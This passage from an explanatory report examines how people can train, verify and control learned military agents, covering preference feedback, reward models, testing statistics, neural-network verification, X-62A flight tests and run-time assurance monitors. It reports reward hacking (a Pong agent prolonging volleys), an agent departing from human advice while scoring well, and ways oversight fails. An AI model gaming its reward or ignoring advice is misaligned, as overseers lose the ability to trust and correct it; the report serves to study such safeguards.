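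*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author is at the Korea Military Academy, uses a task closer to combat than a treasure hunt. In its simulation, five uncrewed boats defend an area against five faster attackers. The boats had already learned to intercept, and the researchers wanted to add preferences about how the boats did this, such as staying inside a set circle, not crossing each other's paths dangerously, and taking one attacker each.

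A single rating for a team of five boats doesn't show which boat was at fault when the team does badly, so Kim and colleagues labelled each boat as good or poor. This raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting the labels from 80.6 to 99.3 percent for dangerous crossings and from 84.0 to 94.7 percent for dividing up the attackers.

But a script generated by ChatGPT, not a person, gave these labels by applying fixed criteria to the record of each game. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule someone has already written, which is much easier than learning an officer's unwritten judgment. Each reward model also used data from 10,000 games of up to 300 seconds. Watching them in real time could take a person more than 800 hours, so a version with human raters would need far fewer games or a much quicker way to review them.

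### Whose preferences does the agent learn?

The commander responsible for an attack may never have rated any of the clips used to train the agent. In these studies, the feedback came from contractors, paid volunteers, the researchers themselves and a script. An armed force could use its own officers, but it would still have to decide which ones, and what to do when they disagree.

Fitting a reward model to raters' choices tends to hide disagreement between them. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer a fast interception to a slower one that stays clear of a helicopter route. A Bradley-Terry model fits this split with a reward difference of about 0.7 in favour of speed, the same difference it would give if every rater found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards speed. But the third who disagreed might be the only raters who know that medical helicopters use the route.

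Voting, which worked well for Ji and Chen, protects an agent from a careless rater, but it also dilutes the opinion of a rater who knows something the others don't. This is harmless in a treasure hunt, but a legal adviser's objection to an attack should count for more than one vote in fifty.

Armies also replace their commanders regularly. A new commander can read a predecessor's standing orders, but preferences trained into a reward model are stored as numbers in a network, and the new commander can only infer them by watching what the agent does.

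### Can raters judge what they see?

People can judge a backflip after two sentences of instruction, but even simple games can be harder to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game were confusing. Military tactics depend even more on context. A drone that turns away from an intruder may be fleeing or drawing the intruder away from the base, and a person watching a two-second clip can't tell which.

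Longer clips help by giving raters more context, but they take more time to watch, and Christiano and colleagues found them more useful per clip but less useful per frame. To judge a deception that takes an hour to work, a rater would have to watch the whole hour or rely on a summary that someone else had prepared. Showing raters how each engagement ended would also help, although in a simulator the ending depends on how the programmers expected the enemy to behave.

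Raters also can't reward what the clip doesn't show. The standard robotics tasks penalise large turning forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see the forces. Raters of a military drone might likewise be unable to see radio emissions that reveal its position. If they saw only camera footage, their feedback wouldn't teach the drone to limit those emissions.

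Training can also discard a rater's uncertainty. When a rater marked two clips as impossible to compare, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the data. This is reasonable, since there is no preference to record, but it means the reward model gets the least guidance on the cases that people find hardest.

### How an agent exploits a flawed reward model

A reward model built from a limited number of comparisons will be wrong somewhere. This is dangerous because reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour the model scores highly. If the model badly overrates one manoeuvre in a hundred, it will look 99 percent accurate in a random check, but the search may well settle on the overrated one. Researchers call this reward hacking.

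Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model could capture only part of the aim when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, a video game resembling table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. An interceptor with a similar fault might follow an intruder indefinitely without stopping it.

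Repeating the cycle is the main defence. Raters who see the endless volleys can mark them down, and the next reward model will score them lower. But each new policy changes which clips the raters see, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, so a reward model that was accurate for the old policy may be inaccurate for the new one. The same work recommends testing a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training, checking whether its probabilities match how often people agree, and examining the behaviour it produces. The last seems the most important for a weapon. The 99.3 percent figure for the boats' reward model is weak evidence of how a policy trained to maximise that reward would behave.

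### Conditions that no rater saw

Raters can correct only the behaviour that comes up during training. In the boat simulation, the attackers rushed straight at their target and never dodged, so raters couldn't teach the boats how to respond to one that did. A policy might still respond sensibly. When Zhang and colleagues tested their agents in conditions absent from training, the benefit of human ratings carried over. But those conditions were new versions of the same games, whereas an enemy in war looks for situations the defender didn't prepare for.

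One partial answer is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which clips to show people, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Disagreement could also signal that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, but not reliably, because models trained on the same comparisons can have the same gaps and agree on a wrong answer.

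Another approach is to improve the simulator. *RENEW* applies preference feedback to a learned model of how the world behaves, so people correct the model's predictions instead of the agent's aims. This may help where raters know how real aircraft move, but it won't help much with a weapon none of them has seen.

### Aims that are hard to write as rules

Hand-written rewards can also be poor measures of what people want. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgment only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Their preference method, which tracks how uncertain the reward model is, reached 88.4 percent of the performance of a hand-shaped reward, while a standard preference method reached 55.2 percent. The resulting policies flew a real drone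 without further training.

Christiano and colleagues argue that feedback is useful when people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't demonstrate or specify it. Many military aims are like this. An officer may know at once that a patrol boat is crowding a fishing vessel, yet struggle to define "crowding" in metres and knots. Feedback seems a good way to teach that sort of judgment.

Feedback is a poor way to teach prohibitions, because other rewards can outweigh a learned preference. Kim and colleagues trained their boats on the original reward plus λ times the feedback reward, where λ is a weight set by the researchers, not the raters. Suppose an interception earns 10 points, but crossing a forbidden boundary to make it loses 3 points of feedback reward. With λ at 1, the best policy is to cross. The boat stays back only if λ is above about 3.3. A ban on firing near a hospital should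 therefore be a fixed limit outside the reward, with feedback teaching the agent how to behave within that limit.

### When the teaching stops

Raters stop influencing an agent when they stop giving feedback, which can be well before the agent is in use. In Ji and Chen's maze games, a person rated the agent for 10 minutes, and the learned reward model then guided its training for another 50 minutes without the person. In a real mission, the raters would be absent unless someone arranged for them to continue, so even a carefully taught agent could operate with a human out of the loop.

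*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) argues that an agent with the wrong objective can't be safe, however good its algorithm, and that every real-world application must also give people a way to intervene. Preference feedback helps only with the objective, so an operator still needs an abort button in case an interceptor mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone.

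Feedback can continue during a deployment. Operators could compare recordings after each mission, and engineers could retrain the policy overnight, which would give them some control over the next mission. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to retest a changed weapon. That rule makes sense here because an update based on human feedback can leave a policy no better or even make it worse, while the people who gave the feedback tend to assume that it helped (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025, *Assessing Policy Updates*).

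## Can people verify what an agent has learned before it is used?

Before a unit uses an agent, someone has to decide that it is fit for service. Directive 3000.09 requires tests under realistic conditions but doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. Suppose an officer has to decide whether to certify a new learned policy for the army base's interceptor drone. The officer can order tests, ask engineers for a mathematical proof, or ask people to study how the policy behaves.

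### Why reading the policy doesn't work

As with the Kitware agent, the officer can't find a line of code that determines how the interceptor treats friendly aircraft. A neural network consists of small units of arithmetic called neurons. In the most common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Engineers can print out every weight, but one weight may affect the response to many inputs, and no single weight stands for "friendly aircraft". Even small networks have thousands of learned numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a well-known set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions at about 13,000 each.

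Trying every input doesn't work either. The collision-avoidance networks take only five numbers as input, but if each number had just 100 possible values, there would be 10 billion combinations. The number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has more than 7,000 digits.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose testers fly 300 simulated friendly aircraft past the base and count a failure whenever the policy launches at one. They see no failures. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

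(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, this gives p = 0.0099, or about 1 percent. For low failure rates, p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p and that of 0.05 is close to −3. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
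| 27 | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the officer can claim that a policy with a failure rate above 1 percent would probably have failed at least once. That may not be good enough, because if 50 friendly aircraft pass the base each day, a 1 percent failure rate means a wrongful launch every two days on average. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would be one every 200 days.

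A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. Testers can't fix the fault and keep the other 299 results, because the fixed policy is a new policy. Choosing among candidates also biases the results. If developers test 40 policies that each fail 1 percent of the time, about two will pass all 300 trials by luck. The developers will pick one of those two, so they need to test it in a new set of trials.

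Simulated trials are cheap, but 30,000 runs in a simulator without rain tell the officer nothing about rain.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the drone's actual use. The overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of encounter:

p = Σ q(s) f(s)

Here q(s) is the share of encounters of kind s, and f(s) is the policy's failure rate in those encounters. Testers choose q for their tests, but in war it depends heavily on what the enemy does.

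Suppose the drone always misses intruders that fly low along a river, and 1 in 10,000 simulated intruders flies this way. If the drone makes no other mistakes, its failure rate in testing is 0.01 percent, and 300 random trials have only a 3 percent chance of including one such flight. An enemy who discovers the weakness will send every intruder low along the river, and the failure rate will rise to 100 percent although the drone's policy hasn't changed.

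Testers can look for weaknesses the way an enemy would. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a training method in which an agent learns to maximise its reward while a second policy, which controls features of the environment, learns to minimise it. The two take turns improving. Testers could use a similar opponent to search for the river route instead of waiting for it to come up at random.

If such a search finds nothing, the officer can claim that a particular team, using a particular simulator for a given number of weeks, could not defeat the policy. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the team didn't choose its attacks at random. The enemy may also have more time to search, and may have a captured drone to practise on.

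### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set, including those that testers would never think of. Engineers specify the set and a condition that the output must meet. Software then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. It may run out of time and give no answer.

A toy network shows how the proof works. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons. The first neuron outputs a − b, or zero if that is negative. The second outputs b − a, or zero if that is negative. The network adds the two results, and engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

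1. The software first bounds each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the sum is at most 2. This is too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both reach 1 at once.
2. The software then splits the problem into cases. If a is at least b, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If b is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the claim is true.

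α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, combines far more refined versions of these two steps. Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 10^90 cases. The bounds must therefore be tight enough to settle most of these cases together.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is the classic example. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs one of five turn advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186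 checks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original checks took seconds to days and that some never finished. Tools in the 2025 competition had 116 seconds for each check.

A proof of this kind is the best answer to an adapting enemy, because no enemy can find a counterexample among the inputs the proof covers. But the proof doesn't show that the inputs are accurate. If jamming makes the radar report the wrong distance to an aircraft, the network may give advice that is right for the reported distance but wrong for the real one.

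The proof also covers a single output, but a collision depends on a series of them. To prove something about a flight, engineers need a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves. One of the 2025 benchmarks modeled a simplified, two-dimensional quadrotor drone, using a second small neural network to approximate its motion. The problem had only 275 parameters, and any proof would apply to the approximation rather than to the drone itself.

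### The limits of size and specification

The size of network that current tools can handle depends on the kind of network and on the question asked about it. Networks in the 2025 competition ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the organisers accept problems without requiring that anyone can solve them. The evidence is firmer for image-recognition networks of about 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Before submitting those problems, the proposers removed the images for which a basic method could already complete the proof, so tools can prove at least some things about networks of that size.

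They usually prove something narrow, such as that slightly changing the pixels of one particular image won't change its label. Transformers, the family of networks behind language models, are harder to verify. One benchmark uses two image-recognising transformers that were shrunk to about 70,000 parameters to make proofs feasible, and they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters, so current methods are far from being able to prove anything useful about a decision-support system built on one.

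Specifying the inputs can be even harder. With ACAS Xu, engineers can express "an intruder straight ahead" as ranges of distance and angle. No one can list the pixel values of every image that shows a medical helicopter. One workaround is to attach a second network that generates images. In a competition benchmark of this kind, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The generator turns these into a picture, and the verification tool tries to prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly. This reduces thousands of pixels to five inputs, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

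Many verification tools reason about exact numbers, while the computer on board rounds them, so an output very close to a limit can fall on the wrong side. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tightened their rules because, under the old ones, one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Verification tools can also have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one. The 2025 competition also included problems with hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reported a proof for one of them was probably faulty.

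A proof lets the officer claim that this network gives a permitted output for every input in this set, apart from rounding errors and faults in the tool. This strong but narrow claim is much better suited to a hard limit on a few measured quantities, such as never launching below a certain altitude, than to recognising a helicopter.

### Watching selected behaviour

Tests and proofs both require someone to define failure in advance. People who watch an agent fly can notice a problem that nobody thought to define, but they can't watch thousands of hours of flight.

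A policy summary is a short selection of the agent's behaviour. Solomon and colleagues credit Amir and Amir with automating the selection. Amir and Amir's software picks moments that are informative or surprising according to the agent's own estimates of how good its actions are. It would include a moment when the agent rates one action far above another, and skip ten minutes of straight flight. Relying on the agent's estimates is a weakness. If the agent never learned that shooting at a medical helicopter is bad, it may rate firing and holding fire about equally, and the software may leave that encounter out of the summary.

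Other tools explain individual decisions. A saliency map highlights the parts of a camera image that most affected the output. If the map shows that a classifier relied on the sky behind an aircraft, the officer has a good reason to reject the classifier. A map centred on the aircraft is a much weaker reason to accept it, because a classifier can rely on the right part of the image and still misjudge the object.

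### Can people tell whether an update helped?

Solomon and colleagues tested this with 280 people recruited online. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it gained or lost points by picking up coloured balls and lost points by touching lava. In each of five rounds they corrected its moves, and the system then offered the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

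Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group got the new policy automatically, with only a notice of the update. In that group, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent's average score across 18 boards.

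When an update had not improved the policy overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The familiar board did help people judge whether an update had improved play on that board. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so an officer can't infer from reviewers' satisfaction that they understood the change.

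The participants were untrained and judged a simple game, and experienced pilots might do better with a drone. A more serious limitation is that the software needed a reliable score to find the most revealing board, and with that score it could have calculated which policy was better without asking anyone. Armed forces need human reviewers mainly for aims that nobody can score. Software could instead pick the situations where the two policies act most differently and let people judge which policy is better, but this study didn't test that method.

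### Did the agent follow the advice?

An agent can succeed at its task while ignoring what a person taught it. Suppose an officer advises the interceptor drone to stay clear of a helicopter route, and the drone then performs well in tests. The officer may assume that it took the advice, even though no test intruder came near the route.

*Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) proposes a way to check whether an agent has followed a person's advice. The person compares pictures of situations in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and software turns the results into a tree with the favourite at the top. The agent's training reward combines the task's reward with this advice, and the agent learns how much weight to give the advice in each situation. The software then repeats the tournament, using the combined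 reward to pick the winners, and builds a second tree. If the two trees differ, the agent has departed from the advice.

The researchers tried this on a simulated humanoid robot that was rewarded for walking. When the advice matched the task, the two trees matched. In a second experiment, the advice was to prefer standing upright. The robot still reached a nearly optimal score, so its advisers might have thought it had followed their advice, but its tree showed that it preferred bent postures.

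Verma and colleagues then showed the mismatched trees to 20 people. All 20 recognised that the trees expressed different preferences, and 17 agreed that the robot's tree favoured bent postures. The result is promising, but the test was weak because the researchers told participants what the first tree preferred and asked whether the second preferred the opposite. They don't report showing anyone a matching pair, so a person who always answered "different" would have had a perfect score. Even without these flaws, 20 correct answers out of 20 would be consistent with an error rate as high as 14 percent.

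The tree also describes what the policy was rewarded for, which can differ from what the policy does. It could show that training overrode the officer's advice about the route, but the officer would still need flights near the route to see whether the drone avoids it. With human inspection alone, the officer can claim only that competent people looked at certain situations and found nothing wrong.

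### Who checked the X-62A

Learned policies have flown a real fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The work grew out of simulated dogfights held in 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the opponents ranged from expert fighter pilots to programs that flew like cruise missiles. Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the simulation, reports that the winning agent beat an Air Force pilot 5–0.

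Those wins depended on the simulator having no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Without such rules, agents consistently beat human pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers added the rules before the live flights. Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and by September 2023 they were flying it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Several organisations checked different parts of the system.

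| Who | What they checked | What that left open |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA and the Test Pilot School | That agents were routinely safe in simulation before they flew | Anything the simulator got wrong |
| Johns Hopkins APL | That each team's agent worked with the aircraft's software, and that the safety and training rules worked before flight | APL also wrote some of the agents, so it was partly checking its own work |
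| Safety pilots on board | How the agents behaved in the air, with a switch to disengage them | Situations they did not fly |
| Lockheed Martin, in a 2025 project | Whether its agents flew the real aircraft as they had flown the simulated one | The company was judging its own agents |

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* also mentions fixed conditions for breaking off an exercise, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. In these accounts, the case for safety rests on simulation, crews and limits like this one, rather than on proofs about the networks.

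The pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). This is a good result for the combination of agent, limits and crew, but weaker evidence about the agent alone, since 21 flights without a disengagement are still consistent with a disengagement rate of up to about 13 percent per flight. The public also can't judge how well the agents fought, because the results are classified.

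The opponents and conditions were limited too. A test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. Tests that ended in April 2026 added a real infrared sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights and locked on to its target by itself, a task human operators had done in the earlier dogfights. Even if no attempt failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 10.5 percent. At the same pace, the Air Force would need nearly 9,000 flights to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 from live intercepts alone.

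Crews also found some of the agents' behaviour hard to judge. In the 2025 project, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to dodge simulated missiles, and testers moved the best ones through increasingly realistic simulators. At least five went on to fly. Aerospace America describes one that banked right and pushed the nose over to turn left, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot wouldn't normally evade a missile that way, but testers couldn't tell just by watching whether the manoeuvre was clever or a flaw. They would have to repeat it many times and count how often the missile hit.

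### What an update does to the evidence

The 13 percent upper bound for the dogfight flights is too low, because it assumes that the same policy flew all 21 times. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes daily retraining, with engineers reprogramming the aircraft overnight for the next morning's flight. If every flight used a new version, each version has only one clean flight, and the upper bound for each is 95 percent.

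An engineer who changes one line of a hand-written program can often trace which functions it affects and retest those. Retraining a network can change every weight, so the old trials are no longer evidence of how the new policy behaves, even if the developers meant to change only one behavior. With enough computers, developers can rerun 30,000 simulated trials overnight. But if they keep adjusting the policy until it passes the same 30,000, it may become tailored to those scenarios, so the testers have to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers.

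Formal proofs also no longer apply when the weights change, but they can be quick to repeat. At 116 seconds each, the 186 ACAS Xu checks take at most six hours on one machine. If an update changes only the sensor, the proof about the network still holds, although the same input may now correspond to a different situation in the world. Even a new version of the software that runs the network can change results that are very close to a limit, which is one reason Ladner and colleagues kept the version fixed for their competition.

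People's knowledge of a policy also goes out of date when the policy is updated. An operator who has spent months learning how the interceptor turns may be wrong about how the new version will turn, and be more confident than a newcomer.

Fast updates made sense on the X-62A because it had a safety trip system and a crew on board who could take over. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits the trip system with letting engineers fly updated agents again within hours. A drone with no crew would have to depend much more on monitors that act during use, or on an officer who refuses updates until the tests are complete.

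Refusing to approve a new version can also be dangerous. If intruders have found a way past a network-defence agent, keeping the old, well-tested version leaves the network open to them. The officer could reasonably approve the new version on less evidence, but limit it to actions that an administrator can reverse until it has been tested more thoroughly. This compromise is harder to apply to an interceptor because fewer of its actions can be reversed.

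## How can people control an agent that is already running?

Once the base's interceptor drone is in service, nobody can retrain it or repeat its tests before each launch, but people can still restrict what it does. They can approve each action, give themselves a short time to cancel it, set limits before the mission, or install a simple monitor that takes over when the drone nears a forbidden state, which engineers call run-time assurance.

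| Design | What people do | What happens if nobody reacts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Authorise this launch | The interceptor stays on its launcher | Time and evidence to judge each launch |
| Veto window | Cancel a launch that is about to happen | The interceptor launches | An operator who spots the wrong launches in time |
| Limits set in advance | Fix the area, the hours and the kinds of target | The system acts within the limits | Conditions staying roughly as planners expected |
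| Run-time assurance | Define the forbidden states and a backup manoeuvre | The monitor switches to the backup | Accurate measurements and a reliable backup |

A unit can combine these designs. For example, it could require approval near the helicopter route, allow a veto window elsewhere, and use run-time assurance to keep the drone inside its area in both cases.

### Approving each action

Approval looks like the strictest design because nothing happens without it, but its value depends on what the operator can check. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in having the software if reviewers redo its analysis, and little point in having reviewers if they don't. This somewhat overstates the problem, as the article partly concedes, because a reviewer can catch some errors without repeating the analysis. For example, an operator who knows that the supply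 helicopter arrives at six can reject the identification of a "hostile drone" on its route at that time.

But the operator needs to see the route and the time. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes a cyber-defence agent that gives its operator, who is under time pressure, an "approve" button and a generated summary but no view of the evidence or the alternatives. It calls this "liability sinking" rather than meaningful oversight, because the operator takes the blame for a decision they lacked the means to make. A better screen would show the log entries the agent flagged as suspicious, the services a disconnection would interrupt, and any milder option, such as removing the malware.

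When reviewers can't verify the decisions they approve, an armed force has two honest options, according to The Cipher Brief. It can slow the system down or narrow its scope until review is possible, or it can admit that the system is effectively autonomous and design the other controls accordingly.

### Veto windows

With a veto window, the software announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone cancels it. Whether this is better than requiring approval depends largely on the actions the operator doesn't get to review.

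Suppose the software proposes 100 launches, 95 at hostile drones and 5 at friendly aircraft. The operator judges every case correctly but reaches only 80 in time. On average, 19 of the other 20 launches are aimed at hostile drones and 1 at a friendly aircraft. If each launch needs approval, none of the 20 happens, and 19 hostile drones get through. With a veto window, launches go ahead unless the operator stops them, so all 20 happen and the system attacks a friendly aircraft. The veto window is the better choice only if 19 hostile drones would do more harm than one mistaken attack, which is more plausible if the friendly aircraft has no crew.

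Designers also have to decide when the operator's time window starts. If it starts when the software makes its decision and the picture takes four seconds to reach the screen, a ten-second window gives the operator only six seconds. The amount of time an attack allows for the window is a separate problem.

If the radio link breaks, the system can't distinguish an operator who has chosen not to veto from one whose veto never arrived. Designers could make the system hold fire whenever it loses contact with the operator's console. That would preserve the veto, but an enemy could then stop the defence from firing by jamming the link.

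The X-62A fighter avoided this problem because the safety pilots on board had an independent switch. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had previously been off limits in flight partly because there was no such independent control. An interceptor drone, however, has no room for a safety pilot.

For reversible actions, the window for human intervention can also come after the action. A network-defence agent could isolate a computer at once and give an administrator ten minutes to reconnect it before other services start to fail. The attacker loses access immediately, and a mistaken isolation interrupts one computer's work for at most ten minutes.

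### Limits set in advance

A commander who can't judge every launch can still reduce the number of mistakes by limiting when and where the system operates. In the earlier calculation, an interceptor that wrongly launches at 1 percent of 50 friendly aircraft a day does so every two days on average. If the commander switches it on for only six hours a day and covers only half of the airspace, and the traffic is evenly spread, about six friendly aircraft a day come within its reach. With the same 1 percent error rate, it would then make a wrongful launch about every 16 days.

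This leaves the base with no automatic defence for the other 18 hours or in the other half of the sky. An enemy who works out the schedule will attack when the defence is off.

Limits also differ in how well a machine can enforce them. A clock can enforce a time limit, and satellite navigation can enforce a limit on area unless the enemy jams it or feeds it false positions. But a limit on target type, such as "attack only uncrewed aircraft", works only if the software can recognise uncrewed aircraft, and the classifier that does this may be the component the commander doesn't trust. So a limit on area or time seems a much firmer safeguard than one on target type, even if the latter sounds more humane.

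### Run-time assurance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, an automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

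That system supervised a human pilot, but the same design can supervise a neural network. It works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "continue at this speed".
2. A monitor measures the vehicle's position and motion, and checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the vehicle within its limits.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If the vehicle is about to lose that option, the monitor switches to a trusted controller, which carries out the backup manoeuvre. This may be as simple as braking or turning away.
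5. Once the vehicle meets a release condition, the learned controller can take over again.

Engineers call this switching arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a practical complement to testing and proof, because engineers cannot yet completely verify realistic learned systems.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. This avoids much of the trouble that updates cause for tests and proofs. The X-62A's safety system, for example, dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, it stayed the same when engineers upgraded the jet to run machine-learning models.

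### How early the switch must happen

A vehicle can still be within its limits when it is already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit the wall, but it isn't in a safe one because no driver could stop it in time. The monitor has to switch while the vehicle is still safe, well before it reaches the limit.

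Suppose the interceptor is a type that can brake to a hover, and it is flying at 40 m/s towards a line that it must not cross. It can brake at 5 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking b, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v² / (2b)

The first term is the distance it covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. For a monitor that reacts in 0.2 seconds:

d = 40 × 0.2 + 40² / (2 × 5) = 8 + 160 = 168 m

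For a person who takes 3 seconds to notice, decide and press a button:

d = 40 × 3 + 160 = 280 m

If the drone is 200 metres from the line, the monitor can leave the learned controller in charge for another 32 metres. If a person only begins to react at that point, the drone will cross the line at about 28 m/s and stop 80 metres beyond it.

A designer can help the person by making the system alert them earlier. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses simulated flights to calibrate alerts for test pilots, stresses that an alert must leave the pilot time to abort the manoeuvre. But earlier alerts are less certain. At 280 metres the drone is still seven seconds from the line and may be about to turn by itself, so many alerts will be false alarms.

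The figure of 168 metres is accurate only if the numbers used to calculate it are. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 208 metres to stop, and a monitor that switches at 168 will let it overshoot by 40. Designers can add a margin for this, but each added metre reduces the space in which the learned controller can operate.

Underestimating the backup controller can also make the monitor switch too early. If engineers can only certify that the trusted controller brakes at 2.5 m/s², the switch has to happen at 328 metres, even though the drone could stop in half that distance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the monitor several trusted controllers and calculating during operation which states each can recover from in the current conditions.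 The paper reports that a mobile-robot system using this method stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults and shielded a controller trained to copy demonstrations.

Some backups are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checks during operation instead. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

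Engineers also need to decide when the learned controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design it never does. An interceptor that brakes at the boundary would then hover there for the rest of the battle, safe but unable to carry out its mission. If control returns as soon as the drone is safe again, the two controllers may switch back and forth at the boundary. A release condition such as "300 metres from the boundary and moving away" avoids both problems. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller during operation after it has issued an unsafe command. The monitor's guarantee still holds after retraining, but earlier evidence of how well the controller performs its mission no longer applies.

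### Flight tests of run-time assurance

An ordinary fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at a boundary, so its backup has to be a turn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a level 180-degree turn as the backup on the X-62A. The radius of such a turn is

R = v² / (g tan φ)

where g is gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so a jet flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least that far away.

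Their system doesn't switch abruptly. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The system sets λ from the remaining safety margin, which the software finds by predicting what would happen if the backup turn started now. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. It reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

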